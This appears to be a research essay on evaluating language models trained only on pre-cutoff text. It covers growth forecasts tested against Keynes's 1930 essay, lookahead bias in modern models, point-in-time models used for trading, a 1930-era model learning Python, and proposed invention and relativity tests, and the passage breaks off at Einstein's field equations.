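At 2% a year this is 1.02^96, or about 6.7. The arithmetic is trivial, and all the judgement goes into choosing *g*.

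John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) gave several growth figures that a reader of the time could have projected forward. Keynes thought the standard of life in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the modern age, after thousands of years with little progress. He put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1% a year, and noted that American factory output per head was 40% higher in 1925 than in 1919. The table projects each figure over 96 years, taking 1700 as the start of the fourfold rise. It also includes the growth of American income per head from 1870 to 1929, which economic historians later put at about 1.8% a year.

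| Trend | Growth per year | Multiple after 96 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold rise since 1700 | 0.6% | 1.8 |
| Technical efficiency | 1% | 2.6 |
| US income per head, 1870–1929 | 1.8% | 5.5 |
| Round figure | 2% | 6.7 |
| US factory output per head, 1919–1925 | 5.8% | 218 |

The true figure is close to the one in the fourth row. According to ArtsJournal (2023), American income per head, adjusted for inflation, was about six times as high in 2022 as in 1922, a growth rate of 1.8% a year. The official series for output per head begins in 1929 and shows a rise of about sevenfold by the mid-2020s. The two figures differ because they cover different years and measure slightly different things, but a guess of 6.7 is close to both.

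So the information was available, but a reader also had to decide that six boom years in American factories were a poor guide to a century, and that the slow eighteenth century was a poor guide too. A vintage model would need the same judgement, and a test should look for it, since almost any model that can do a little arithmetic can compound a 2% rate if given the rate.

### Keynes's forecast

Keynes made the same kind of estimate and got it right. He predicted that a hundred years later the standard of life "in progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high. That range corresponds to growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Elsewhere in the essay he calculated that capital growing at 2% a year would increase seven and a half times in a century. (The sum actually comes to 7.2.)

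He was writing in a slump, when many people thought the great age of growth was over. He argued that the slump came from the economy changing too fast, and that technical progress and compound interest would continue despite it. To show the effect of compound interest, he traced £40,000 of the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. At 3¼% a year it would have grown to about £4 billion by 1930, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments.

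A forecaster could predict a century of growth even in the year the Depression set in, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Suppose that growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that each year is independent of the last. Over three years, expected growth is about 6% with a standard deviation of 5 × √3, or about 9 points, so income may not rise. Over 96 years, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income is 0.05 × √96, or 0.49, which is a factor of about 1.6 either way. The likely range is then wide, about 4 to 11 times the starting income, but even the low end is a large increase.

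This forecast looks better than it should, though, because we already know that the United States kept growing. Argentina was richer than Italy or Japan in 1930, but its income per head has since risen only about threefold, while Japan's has risen more than tenfold. Someone in 1930 who applied the same method to the United States, Argentina and Japan would have been about right only for the United States. Keynes's phrase "progressive countries" is also somewhat flexible, since one can decide afterwards which countries were progressive.

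Keynes's other famous prediction, that the working week would fall sharply, was wrong. Friedman (2015) points out in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that the essay forecast this alongside a rapid rise in productivity. Keynes reasoned that people eight times richer could meet their absolute needs, such as food and shelter, with very little work. They would still want something to do, so he suggested "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

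Predicting working hours also depended partly on extrapolating trends. American factory workers put in about 60 hours a week in 1890 and about 50 by the late 1920s. A straight line through those two figures reaches about 25 hours in 2026, and a constant percentage decline reaches about 32. Factory workers actually work about 40. Most of the fall in hours after 1930 came early, and Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* dates the end of the decline to the 1980s. It adds that well-off people took most of the productivity gains after that, so many workers never had the choice that Keynes imagined.

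Keynes himself also mentioned the obstacle, a second class of needs that come from wanting to feel superior to others, which he wrote "may indeed be insatiable". He expected these needs to matter less as people grew richer, but a reader could have concluded the opposite from the same page. Income and working hours both had long, steady trends in 1930, and it's hard to see how a model could have learned from the record that only one of them would continue.

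### Statistics, theories and accidents

Some features of the later economy were easier to foresee. Farming employed about half of American workers in 1880 and about a fifth in 1930, and machines were still replacing them. Keynes thought that within his readers' lifetimes, all of farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the effort they then took. Farming now employs under 2% of American workers. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which he said happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Both ideas were in print by 1930, so a vintage model with that cutoff could have learned them.

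Other features would be hard to ask about. Economists had published estimates of national income before 1930, but the modern system of national accounts dates from Simon Kuznets's 1934 report to the US Senate and the work of his successors. A vintage model asked to forecast "GDP growth" would fail because its training data doesn't contain the term. This is only a gap in vocabulary, which a tester can fill by asking about the total value of everything a country produces in a year.

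A missing theory is a bigger gap. Keynes published his *General Theory* in 1936, and according to Project Syndicate it gave governments the intellectual tools to fight the unemployment caused by slumps. Some of its ingredients were already in print. In the 1930 essay, Keynes complained that the banking and monetary system was keeping interest rates from falling as fast as they should. A very good reasoner might have built something like the later theory from such remarks and the record of earlier slumps. But whether governments would act on it depended on who won elections.

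The course of the Depression also depended on decisions. When Keynes wrote, he estimated that the slump in Britain was wasting no more than 7.5% of national income. American output was already falling, and by 1933 it was down about a quarter, through a series of bank failures and policy choices that nobody had yet made when he wrote. The oil embargo of 1973 and the pandemic of 2020 were even harder to foresee. A model could have learned that wars, embargoes and epidemics happen, and might have allowed for a few bad decades, but it could not have predicted when they would come.

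Keynes wrote that the economic problem might be solved within a century, assuming "no important wars and no important increase in population". A world war began within ten years, and the world's population has since roughly quadrupled, but income in the richest countries still rose about as much as he had predicted.

Nobody appears to have published a vintage model's answers to questions like these. Talkie's description of 2026, as The Decoder reports it, covers population and transport but gives no figure for income, wages or hours. The Nation & Athenaeum, a British weekly, published Keynes's essay in October 1930, two months before talkie's cutoff, so talkie could get the right answer by reciting the essay. TypewriterLM or the 1929 version of Ranke-4B would be a better choice for the test. The tester could put historical growth figures in the prompt, to make up for facts the model failed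 to retain, and see which figures it extrapolates.

### Why ordinary models seem to forecast so well

Economists have far better data for recent decades, and they would like to know how well a language model could have forecast them. But an ordinary model's forecasts suffer from lookahead bias because it has read about the outcomes, and this is evident in both its errors and its successes.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for the bias using events that nobody could have predicted. They had language models pick election winners from candidates' biographies and list the risks facing a company from transcripts of its earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Some of the risk lists mentioned pandemics and Covid, although the calls took place before the pandemic.

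In *Total Recall*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) of the US Federal Reserve measured how much economic history a model has absorbed. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten times for each quarter's figures since the 1940s and averaged the answers. It recalled unemployment and inflation well, with a typical error of 0.07 percentage points on the unemployment rate in the 2010s. It was much less accurate on GDP growth, with a typical error of about 1 point in the 2010s and over 4 in the 1940s. Its growth figures followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

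Errors also grew as the model's April 2024 cutoff approached, and roughly doubled in the final year for most of the series. Crane and colleagues suggest that this is because books and papers about a period appear only months or years later. The same delay probably explains the rise in surprise that Luo and colleagues found shortly before a vintage model's cutoff.

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later, sometimes by a lot. The model confused the two. When asked for the revised figure, it gave answers that behaved like a mixture of about 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When asked for the first estimate, its answers behaved like a mixture of about 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. A model asked to forecast from a past date would therefore start from numbers that partly reflect later revisions, which no forecaster had at the time.

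Crane and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of one quarter affects the answer for the quarter before. They told the model to use nothing from after the quarter in question, then compared two quantities:

recall error = actual growth this quarter − the model's estimate

next quarter's shock = actual growth next quarter − what professional forecasters expected

If the model followed its instructions, its estimate for the previous quarter should be unrelated to the shock, because nobody could have known the shock in advance. A simple comparison found no relationship, but one appeared once the team controlled for current and past growth and the forecasters' expectations. A shock of one percentage point was associated with an estimate 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989. The team calls this preliminary evidence, which seems fair,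 since the result depends on the controls and disappears when they pool all the years.

They then asked the model to pretend to be a forecaster at various dates from 1995 to 2019. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and often somewhat better. But Crane and colleagues warn that these forecasts may draw on later data, and the model did only a little better when it was free to use all its training data.

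In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether GDP growth in a given quarter would be above 2.5%, a threshold that splits past quarters about evenly, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters after, but for only 40% of quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023. The 40% figure can cover only about eight quarters, too few to show that GPT-4o forecasts worse than chance, but the drop does show that its 98% accuracy didn't come from forecasting.

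Hiding the names and dates doesn't reliably help either. GPT-4o identified the company, quarter and year of an earnings call from Ethan Allen, a furniture company, even though the names, numbers, places and dates had been removed. It recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the problem is logical as well as practical. A researcher wants the answer that a model would give if its training had stopped at date *t*, but gets the answer of a model trained on everything, which has different weights. A right answer may come from reasoning or from recall, and a wrong one may come from poor forecasting or from imitating a poor forecaster, as instructed. No output can show which explanation is correct, so no prompt can solve the problem. They add that extra training to make a model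 "forget" has the same weakness, because it may only teach the model to withhold information it still contains.

An ordinary model can still be used for tasks where hindsight doesn't change the answer, such as copying a company's name out of a report. Hindsight can change judgements, though. A model trained on text up to 2007 might label an article about that year's housing market optimistic, while one also trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might label it negative. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text from up to the date they are studying.

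### Forecasting without hindsight

Point-in-time models are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, in this case a recent one. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced two series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with cutoffs that begin in 1999. To check for leakage, the paper tested whether the models could name American presidents, and no model named a president who first took office after its cutoff.

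They then used the models to predict the next day's share prices from financial news, and measured success by the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return divided by how much the return fluctuates. ChronoBERT achieved 4.80, compared with 4.90 for Llama 3.1, a larger modern model trained on text about much of the period. He and colleagues conclude that lookahead bias in this task is modest.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of hindsight, because Llama 3.1 also differs from ChronoBERT in size and design. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) has the same difficulty. It presents versions of ChronoGPT that can answer prompts, including one trained only on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing. It suggests gauging lookahead bias by comparing these versions with ordinary models of similar size. A better comparison would use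 one family of models and change only the training cutoff.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) can make that comparison in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The December 2013 copy was therefore trained on no text from 2014.

They write that a model loses "very little" ability by avoiding lookahead bias, but their final copy scored lower than Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. The gap was small on HellaSwag (72.2% against 76.0%) but larger on the harder ARC science questions (35.1% against 54.9%) and on the average of seven tests (58.1% against 69.2%). Differences in training data and method seem a likelier cause of most of this gap than the cutoff, since the copy's text runs to the end of 2024.

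For the economic test, Kelly and colleagues used news from the Dow Jones wire from January 2014 to May 2020. They used the copy of the model saved at the end of the previous year to turn each article into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. They averaged the embeddings for each company and month and removed whatever the company's size and other known characteristics could explain. Each of the 4,096 numbers then served as a signal for buying some shares and selling others. They combined these signals into one portfolio using a statistical procedure fitted only to past returns.

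The resulting Sharpe ratios were about 1.0 to 1.5, compared with about 0.7 for basic ChronoGPT. These estimates are uncertain, because over six and a half years a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a standard error of roughly 0.5. A month-by-month comparison gives stronger evidence, with the fine-tuned version earning an extra 13% a year after adjusting for what the two portfolios had in common.

The team also ran the whole test with the final copy, which was trained on text covering all of those years, and it did no better. Returns from the fine-tuned model without hindsight included 11% a year that returns from the fine-tuned model with hindsight could not explain. Kelly and colleagues suggest that learning to predict later text changes the embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns.

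Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, found that hindsight did improve trading results. They trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one for each cutoff from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. They showed the models 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. A portfolio that bought on good news and sold on bad had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated them all. With Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter base model, the ratio rose from 3.37 to 3.52.

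The two studies probably disagree because they use the models differently. Yan and colleagues asked for a verdict, and a model's verdict on an early headline can be influenced by what it has learned about the company's later collapse. In the other study, the model only supplied numbers (an embedding), and a procedure fitted only to past returns determined how to use them. Any information about a collapse would be in the embedding, but the procedure would have had no way to identify it.

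Yan and colleagues also give a larger estimate of the effect. They split the 2024 model's verdict into the earlier model's verdict and the difference between the two. Each standard deviation of the difference predicted a next-day return 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. This lookahead premium, as they call it, is almost as large as the 28.3 points predicted by the earlier model's verdict alone, which was made without hindsight.

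That estimate is probably too high. Two models that read the same headline make different mistakes, so combining their verdicts would improve the prediction even if neither had hindsight. The 2024 model is also slightly better in general, averaging 41.8 on standard tests against 39.4 for the 2013 model. It is safer to compare the returns from verdicts with and without hindsight. Verdicts from the 2024 model earned 33.0 basis points per standard deviation and those without hindsight earned 28.3, so hindsight accounts for at most about a seventh of the total.

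The Sharpe ratios range from 0.7 to 4.90, but they can't be compared across studies because the studies used different news, years and trading methods. Only comparisons within a study are very informative, and these consistently show that the models keep most of their success at this task when they can't have read the outcome.

The task is a narrow kind of forecasting, because the model always receives the news before it makes a prediction. Kelly and colleagues' test ran to May 2020, so a model from December 2019 processed the first months of headlines about Covid. It could not have predicted the pandemic, but it could still have inferred from news of governments closing their borders that the closures were bad for airlines. Evans proposed a similar test for a model with a 2019 cutoff.

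## What could it work out about later technology?

A tester can also show a vintage model a later technology in the prompt. Levine and colleagues did this with computer programming, which nobody could have learned from the text of 1930 because electronic computers didn't exist. Their experiment tests whether a model that learned only from old text can pick up a modern skill from a few examples, not whether it could foresee the computer.

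### Writing Python from examples

The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the opening of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program checks the result on test cases.

Levine and colleagues ran the test on a series of vintage models and their modern twins. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

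chance of solving the problem = 1 − (1 − *p*)^100

A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of getting credit. This helps detect a weak ability, but it also makes it easy for a model to get credit by luck.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included code, but the vintage models' scores rose slowly and steadily with training compute. The scale on Levine and colleagues' chart ends at 25%, so even the modern models seem to have solved no more than about 40 of the 164 problems. Every correct solution from a vintage model was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. The rise with compute is encouraging but ambiguous, because larger models also get better at copying and adapting the text in their prompts.

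### One changed sign

The most interesting success was a function called decode_shift. The prompt contained a working function, encode_shift, which replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet. If the letters from a to z are numbers from 0 to 25, the rule is:

encode(*x*) = (*x* + 5) mod 26

"Mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so the alphabet wraps around. The letter w is 22, which becomes 27 and then 1, or b. The task was to write the function that reverses this. Talkie copied the line and changed the plus to a minus:

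decode(*y*) = (*y* − 5) mod 26

Now b is 1, which becomes −4 and then 22, or w again.

Levine and colleagues write that this "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". That may be right, since an exact copy of the encoder would have failed and talkie changed the one character that needed to change. Books on arithmetic and ciphers from before 1931 also explain that subtraction undoes addition, so talkie could have learned the idea from them. But if talkie usually just copied the line and wrote a minus by chance in 3% of attempts, it would still have had a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. The developers don't say how many attempts succeeded, which would help a lot in deciding between these explanations.

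The solution also depended partly on luck. In Python, the remainder of −4 divided by 26 is 22, so the formula turns b into w. In C, the remainder is −4, and the same formula would turn b into a square bracket. Talkie had no obvious way to determine which convention Python follows.

A tester could check for understanding by measuring the probability of a minus sign at that point before and after renaming the function so that nothing in the prompt mentions decoding. If the probability hardly changes, talkie wasn't responding to the request. A harder version would use an encoder that multiplies by 5 instead of adding 5. The correct decoder then multiplies by 21 rather than dividing by 5, because 5 × 21 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26. Number theory textbooks covered this long before 1930, so a model that solved the problem would be applying old mathematics in a new setting.

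The novelist Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, writes that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python "without any problem", but that talkie "can't, not really". This fairly describes the HumanEval result. But the person would have a manual and weeks of practice, while talkie had a handful of examples and no change to its weights. Training talkie further would be closer to how the person would learn.

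### Training talkie as a programmer

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie's base model on 100,000 step-by-step records of software agents reading files, running commands and editing code to complete tasks. The developer then tested the model on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems reported in public Python projects. As a control, ricdomolm gave talkie's modern twin the same training in *talkie-web-coder*.

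| Original training text | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Modern web | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The difference is fewer than six tasks, and most of it comes from one good run by the twin. The standard error is about three tasks, so the results don't establish that the twin is better. They also come from only one fine-tuned model of each kind, and retraining the same model can change its score.

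The gap between the models was very large when they had only a few examples, but it became small or disappeared after both were fine-tuned. This suggests that talkie failed at HumanEval mostly because it had never seen code, and that training on old books had given it much of the general ability that a model of its size gets from the web. If each of the eight processors handled one full-length sequence per training step, the fine-tuning covered about a billion tokens, only 0.4% as many as talkie's original training.

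A less flattering explanation is that both models are bad at the task. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, reports 26.8% on SWE-bench Verified for a modern model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 400,000 such records. That test used a somewhat different set of tasks, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. When two models solve only one task in twenty, a difference in general ability may barely affect their scores. Perhaps the fine-tuning taught both a few routine repairs, and the text they were trained on before that made little difference.

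A third model could help to decide between these explanations. It would have talkie's architecture but start from random weights and go through the same fine-tuning. If it solved almost nothing, much of talkie's 4.48% would be due to its earlier training on old books. This seems the likelier result, since the third model would have to learn English from bug reports, but nobody appears to have tried it. Training talkie and its twin on 1,000, 10,000 and 400,000 records would also help to show whether the gap between them shrinks with more training or widens as scores improve.

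The bug reports and code used for fine-tuning contain plenty of information from after 1930, so the resulting model is no longer a vintage model and researchers can't use it to test foresight.

### Three inventions to aim for

Learning a skill from examples is easier than inventing something. Levine and colleagues propose testing for invention with three documents from after talkie's cutoff: Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process used in photocopiers. They don't report running the test. To produce each of the three, a reader in 1930 would have had to add very different things to what was already known.

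| Target | Available by 1930 | Missing step | Work needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helicopter | lifting rotors, hinged blades, tail rotors | an arrangement that a pilot could control | recombination, then flight trials |
| Turing's paper | the decision problem, the diagonal argument | an exact definition of a mechanical procedure | a new definition, then deduction |
| Xerography | light-sensitive materials, powder that clings to electric charge | using light to shape a pattern of charge | recombination, then a search for materials |

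#### The helicopter

Sikorsky filed the helicopter patent in June 1931, only six months after talkie's cutoff. It shows one large rotor for lift and a small one on the tail. The tail rotor is there because an engine that turns the main rotor one way pushes the body of the aircraft the other way. The twisting force, or torque, is the engine's power divided by the rotor's speed of rotation. Suppose the engine delivers 56 kilowatts and the rotor turns at 26 radians per second, or about 250 revolutions per minute:

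torque = 56,000 ÷ 26 ≈ 2,150 newton-metres

sideways push needed 6 metres behind the rotor = 2,150 ÷ 6 ≈ 360 newtons

That force is about the weight of 37 kilograms, which a small propeller can supply. A model could do this calculation with any mechanics textbook of the time, but it might be unnecessary, since Boris Yuriev had designed a helicopter with a tail rotor in Russia in 1912, and Albert von Baumhauer had tested one in the Netherlands in the 1920s.

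Another difficulty is that in forward flight, a blade moving forward meets faster air than one moving back, so it produces more lift and tips the aircraft over. Juan de la Cierva had dealt with this in the autogiro, an aircraft with an unpowered rotor, by hinging the blades so they could flap. It flew in 1923.

In 1930 nobody had a combination of these parts that a pilot could reliably control, and only flying could show which combination would work. Sikorsky's VS-300 first flew freely in 1940, five years after the patent. The team kept rebuilding it, at one point with three tail rotors, and returned to a single one at the end of 1941. In Germany, Henrich Focke's Fw 61 had flown successfully in 1936 with two large rotors side by side, so it didn't need a tail rotor to cancel the torque. A test that accepted only Sikorsky's design would therefore have rejected Focke's working one.

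A vintage model could plausibly produce something like Sikorsky's patent. It couldn't establish that the design would work, but Sikorsky didn't know that in 1931 either.

#### Turing's paper

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide whether any formula of a basic system of logic is valid. Their book was in German and talkie's training text is mostly English, but Frank Ramsey described the problem in English in a paper published in 1930. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone first had to define what counts as a procedure. Turing defined it as anything a machine could do by following a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape.

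Most of what follows is deduction, using a method that Georg Cantor had published in 1891. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Each machine's table of rules can serve as its description, so we can put all possible machines in a numbered list.
2. Suppose that some machine could tell, from any description, whether the machine described would go on printing 0s and 1s forever.
3. We could then build a new machine that uses it to pick out the ones that print forever. The new machine prints the opposite of the first one's first digit, then the opposite of the second one's second digit, and so on.
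4. The new machine also prints forever, so it must be one of those it picks out. If it is the fiftieth, its fiftieth digit has to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. The machine in step 2 therefore can't exist.

Turing then showed that a procedure for deciding whether any given logical formula is provable could also be used to solve problems about machines that no machine can solve, so no such procedure exists.

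Talkie's corpus should lack Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of proof, which Turing had. But Emil Post had reached much of Turing's result by 1921, starting from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, though he didn't publish it. Alonzo Church published another proof in 1936. Post's work is unusually good evidence that books available in English before 1930 were enough. If talkie can't reach the result, the most likely reason is that the model is too weak.

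#### Xerography

Carlson worked with patents and wanted an easier way to copy documents. Willoughby Smith had reported in 1873 that selenium conducts electricity better in light, and Georg Lichtenberg had found in the eighteenth century that powder clings to patterns of charge on a surface. Carlson's method combines the two effects. It charges a plate with a light-sensitive coating in the dark, then projects an image of the page onto it. Light from the white parts of the page drains the charge away, but charge remains where the letters are. Powder sticks to those places, and a sheet of paper pressed against the plate picks it up.

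Carlson worked out much of xerography by reading in the New York Public Library, and he first applied for a patent in 1937, a year before he made an image. Xerography is therefore a promising test for a model that can only read. But Carlson's reading included articles from the 1930s, so a model with a 1930 cutoff would have less information to work from.

The coating was a harder problem. Charge leaks through a material in a typical time given by:

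leakage time = resistivity × permittivity

Permittivity measures how a material responds to an electric field, and for a typical coating it might be 5 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre. To hold its charge for a minute in the dark, the coating needs a resistivity of about 10¹² ohm-metres. In bright light, the resistivity has to fall at least a hundredfold so that the charge drains in under a second. A good reasoner in 1930 could have worked out this requirement, but not which materials meet it. The light-sensitive cells of the time used a grey crystalline form of selenium, which conducts too well in the dark. Carlson's assistant, Otto Kornei, made the first image with sulphur in 1938, and researchers at the Battelle Memorial Institute later found that a glassy form of selenium worked much better. The first really successful office copier, the Xerox 914, came out in 1959.

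The question of whether a model could have invented xerography might refer to the idea, the patent or the copier. A model trained on text up to 1930 might have reached the idea, but reasoning alone would not have produced Battelle's measurements.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Workshops also depend on knowledge that never gets into print. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. Everyone who got one working had been in contact with someone who already had. The scientists who wrote the papers often didn't know which details mattered, such as the length of a particular wire, so they left things out without meaning to hide them.

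Old text has the same gap, possibly a larger one. An inventor writes a patent to claim an idea, and may leave out the adjustments that make it work. Few people publish their failures. Sikorsky built two unsuccessful helicopters in Kiev around 1910, and whatever he learned from them about vibration and balance stayed mostly in his memory. Some craft knowledge did get into books, such as *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas*, which Levine and colleagues used in talkie's post-training. But a book of recipes covers jobs that people already know how to do.

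A tester could supply some of the experimental results the model lacks. The model would propose an experiment, and the tester would reply with its actual result. For example, if the model asked how quickly charge leaks from sulphur, the tester would give the figure for sulphur without mentioning selenium. This would measure how well the model chooses experiments, which was much of the work in developing both the helicopter and the copier. The tester would need to answer bad proposals in as much detail as good ones, because a more detailed reply could reveal the right direction.

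### How to score an attempt

A simple pass or fail would waste most of the information in these tests, since today's vintage models will nearly always fail. A ladder of hints gives a finer measure. The tester starts with only the problem and adds help until the model succeeds. For xerography, the ladder might look like this:

| Step | What the prompt contains | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
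| 0 | an office needs dry copies of a typed page within a minute | find the whole method |
| 1 | a suggestion to use electrical attraction | find the two effects and combine them |
| 2 | the facts about selenium and about charged powder | combine them |
| 3 | a charged plate, with the image of a page shining on it | work out what to do next |
| 4 | the full method, next to several that fail | recognise the one that works |

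The model's score is the earliest step at which it reliably succeeds. We can also estimate how much information each hint provides. If an expert can list 64 plausible approaches and a hint rules out all but eight, the hint has supplied three of the six bits needed to pick the right one. The tester should build a similar ladder for an invention that sounds sensible but doesn't work, because a model that "invents" it as easily as the real one is only following the hints.

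The hints need to use words the model knows. *TimeCapsule* (2026) asked a model trained on text up to 1875 about a computer, and the answer described a "hypertrophied lung". The paper calls this a logical inference that follows the period's meanings from computing to statistics, to statistics of death, to diseased lungs. But a reader in 1875 would have taken "computer" to mean a person who calculates, so loose association in a weak model explains the answer better than inference does.

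Asking talkie for a "photocopier" would test its vocabulary, so the tester should describe the machine's purpose in ordinary words of the period.

The tester can also compare probabilities, as with rival forecasts, by writing out the true design and several plausible alternatives and measuring the bits of surprise for each. The probability for the true design is:

P(true) = 2^(−bits for the true design) ÷ sum of 2^(−bits) over all the designs

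If the true design scores 300 bits and three alternatives score 302, 305 and 306, the model gives the true design a probability of about 77%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Style can distort this measure. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that modern models could score below chance on questions with long answers, because they gave higher probability to wrong answers in modern prose than to authentic old ones. One person should therefore write all the designs, at the same length and in the same period style. The tester can also measure each design's surprise with and without the problem in the prompt, and count only how much the problem lowers it.

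Base models are the better choice for this, because post-training can evidently change a model's probabilities a great deal without changing the historical text it learned from. In tests by Luo and colleagues, post-training raised talkie's average surprise at events before its cutoff from 1.138 to 1.320 bits per byte. For the version of TypewriterLM trained on the small set of examples, average surprise rose from 1.235 to 1.958.

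Written proposals need human judges, and hindsight affects the judges too. Someone who knows how a photocopier works may read "an electrified plate" as most of the invention. To prevent this, the tester can mix the model's proposals with real ideas from the period, including failures, rewrite them all in the same style, and hide where each came from. The judges should agree in advance on which features a proposal must have, and accept any design that would work, so that both Focke's helicopter and Sikorsky's would pass. They also need to see every proposal or a random sample, because with enough attempts one will probably resemble a real invention by chance, just as a stray minus sign could have solved decode_shift.

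The tester first has to check for leaks of later text into the training data. Helicopters were flying before the end of the Second World War, so the leaked text from which talkie learned about the war could also have described tail rotors. Asking the model about Sikorsky, the VS-300 and later helicopters would catch the more obvious leaks.

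## Could it rediscover relativity or quantum theory?

The target in Hassabis's 1911 test is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, rather than a machine. When Hassabis proposed the test in February 2026, he said that a system able to pass it would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. By AGI, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

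He had suggested a similar test to *Time* magazine in 2025. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the target. Einstein published that theory in 1905. It describes how measurements of time and distance differ between observers moving at constant speeds, but doesn't cover gravity.

### How to run the test

In May 2026 five researchers published a fuller protocol for an "Einstein test", which could use any past breakthrough:

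1. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance.
2. The committee collects what people knew before the breakthrough and leaves out everything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time faced, without pointing to the facts that turned out to matter.
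4. The system can ask for experiments. The testers supply the result if the experiment was possible at the time. If it wasn't, the system can design another approach, and the testers have to carry it out.
5. The test ends when the system offers an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Keeping the target secret improves on Hassabis's version, because a developer who knows the target is general relativity can choose post-training that favours it, perhaps without meaning to.

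Neutral guidance is much harder to give. For special relativity, the researchers suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and the first direct measurement came in 1938. It is one of the theory's main predictions, so this prompt would give away part of the answer. It would be fairer to ask why every attempt had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

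It's also unclear what counts as formally equivalent. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had a theory in which motion through the ether shrinks objects and slows processes inside them. In its finished form it predicts the same measurements as special relativity. A system that reached Lorentz's theory would have the right equations, but most physicists think Einstein's main achievement was to drop the ether and absolute time. Testers need to decide beforehand whether they are looking for the equations or for that change of view.

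### What the choice of year gives away

Text up to 1911 contains more of general relativity than Hassabis's description suggests. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, traces the theory back to 1907, when Einstein was writing a review of special relativity and realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no weight. This led to the equivalence principle, which holds that no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Einstein published the idea in 1907 and developed it in a 1911 paper.

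| Ingredient of general relativity | First in print |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics of curved spaces | Bernhard Riemann, 1868, developed by others up to 1900 |
| Mercury's unexplained motion | Urbain Le Verrier, 1859 |
| Special relativity | Einstein, 1905 |
| Equivalence principle | Einstein, 1907 |
| Space and time as a single geometry | Hermann Minkowski, 1908 |
| A general description of energy, momentum and pressure (the stress-energy tensor) | Max Laue, 1911 |
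| Gravity as the curvature of space and time | Einstein and Marcel Grossmann, 1913 |
| The correct equations | Einstein, November 1915 |

So a model with a 1911 cutoff would have to find only the last two. Newton's theory describes gravity with one number at each point, the potential φ, which depends on the density of matter ρ:

∇²φ = 4πGρ

Einstein's final equations are:

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ

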